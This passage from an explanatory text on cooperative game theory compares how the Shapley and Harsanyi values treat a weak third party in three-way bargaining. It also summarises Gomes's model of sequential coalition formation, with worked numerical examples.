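Shapley's solution nevertheless gives each party 1/3. With equal weights, every option is worth a total of 1, so all three pairs count as equally strong and the Shapley value divides the total equally. The parties can reach this outcome with a lottery that gives the first option a probability of about 58 per cent. However, the calculation assumes that party 3 can transfer some of its 0.8 to a partner, which it cannot do.

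Harsanyi's solution gives party 3 less. Equal weights are again the right ones. Parties 1 and 2 each get a dividend of 0.5 from their coalition. In a coalition with party 3, the partner can have at most 0.2, so both members get a dividend of 0.2. The dividends add up to 0.7 each for parties 1 and 2 and 0.4 for party 3. That is 1.8 in total, but the whole group has only 1 to distribute. Each party therefore gives up about 0.27, which leaves about 0.43 each for parties 1 and 2 and about 0.13 for party 3.

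Hart later calculated Harsanyi's solution for Roth's example and one by Wayne Shafer. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, concluded that the difficulties "disappear" and that the results largely agree with intuition. In the problem above, this depends on how much party 3 leaves for its partner:

| Partner's utility | Party 3's utility with a partner | Party 3 under Shapley's solution | Party 3 under Harsanyi's solution |
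|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Harsanyi's solution reduces the difficulty, because it gives party 3 less when party 3 has less to offer. But it doesn't remove the difficulty, because if parties 1 and 2 can agree on their favourite option by themselves, party 3 should get nothing in every row.

One can defend a positive share for party 3 if the parties don't all meet at once. Suppose party 3 approaches party 1 first and offers it 0.4. If party 1 refuses, party 2 might accept a similar offer and leave party 1 with nothing. Party 1 does better to accept if it thinks the chance of this is above 20 per cent, or above 80 per cent if the offer is only 0.1. This supports a share that depends on the offer, as in Harsanyi's solution, but not a constant 1/3. It also assumes that parties 1 and 2 cannot talk first, though they have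 a strong reason to do so.

In *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, Harsanyi (1980) replied that cooperative solutions in general often lead to similar difficulties. He recommended replacing them with models of the bargaining itself, in which each party makes its own moves. This does little to defend the two solutions, but it suggests a way to settle disputes like this one, because a model of the moves has to specify who can talk to whom.

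Such models do not necessarily support the solutions that prompted the debate. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) analysed a bargaining procedure that leads to the Shapley value when the parties can pay each other and to the Nash solution in pure bargaining. For general problems without payments, it leads to a different solution, the consistent value of Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen. Within a certain class of variations on the procedure, any that gives the Shapley value when payments are possible also leads to the consistent value in these general problems.

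### Negotiating one offer at a time

*A Theory of Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions* (Gomes, 1999) models three parties who each own an asset and can pay each other. In each round, a randomly chosen party may offer to buy one or both of the others' assets. An offer to both can require that both accept, or it can allow one purchase to go ahead without the other. After two parties merge, the pair keeps negotiating with the third. If each party's strategy depends only on who has merged and whose turn it is to propose, the model has exactly one equilibrium outcome.

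The outcome is the Nash solution if each pair's assets are worth less than a third of what all three are worth together. To explain this limit, suppose a single asset is worth nothing, a pair is worth v and all three are worth t. A pair that merges first splits the remaining gain t − v equally with the third party, so it ends up with (t + v)/2. An equal three-way split would give its two members 2t/3, so merging first benefits them only if v is greater than t/3.

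This threshold is stricter than the one for the core. If every pair can secure 1, the equal split is in the core whenever t is at least 3/2, but a pair gains by merging first unless t is at least 3. The thresholds differ because the core depends only on what a pair could get if it never dealt with the third party again, while in Gomes's model the pair can leave, improve its position and come back.

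If parties 1 and 2 are the only pair that can secure 1, and t is 1.2, they form what Gomes calls a natural coalition. They merge first and then get 1.1 between them, or 0.55 each, while party 3 gets 0.1. This is close to the Kohlberg-Neyman value of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.07.

If every pair can secure 1 and t is 1.2, the core is empty, but Gomes's model still predicts a definite outcome. Before the talks begin, each party expects 0.4, an equal split like that under the Nash solution and the Kohlberg-Neyman value. The actual shares are unequal. When the parties are very patient, whoever proposes first can buy one other party's asset for about 0.4 and then get 1.1 in the deal with the third. This leaves the proposer with 0.7, its partner with 0.4 and the third party with 0.1. Among the problems he studied, Gomes found that the outcome is the Shapley value in those where any coalition might form.

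In his model, a merger can also help or harm the party outside it. Suppose the parties in Treutlein's second example could pay each other. If parties 1 and 2 merged first, they could secure 16 and party 3 could secure 5. Agreement among all three would produce 29, which is 8 more than those amounts combined, and each side would get half of the extra 8. Party 3 would receive 9, compared with 15 if nobody had cooperated, even though the total would rise from 25 to 29.

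In other cases one party is pivotal, meaning it can form a coalition with either of the others, but those two do not form one with each other. Gomes's example is a firm with two workers, who do better by negotiating separately with the firm than by bargaining for wages as a union.
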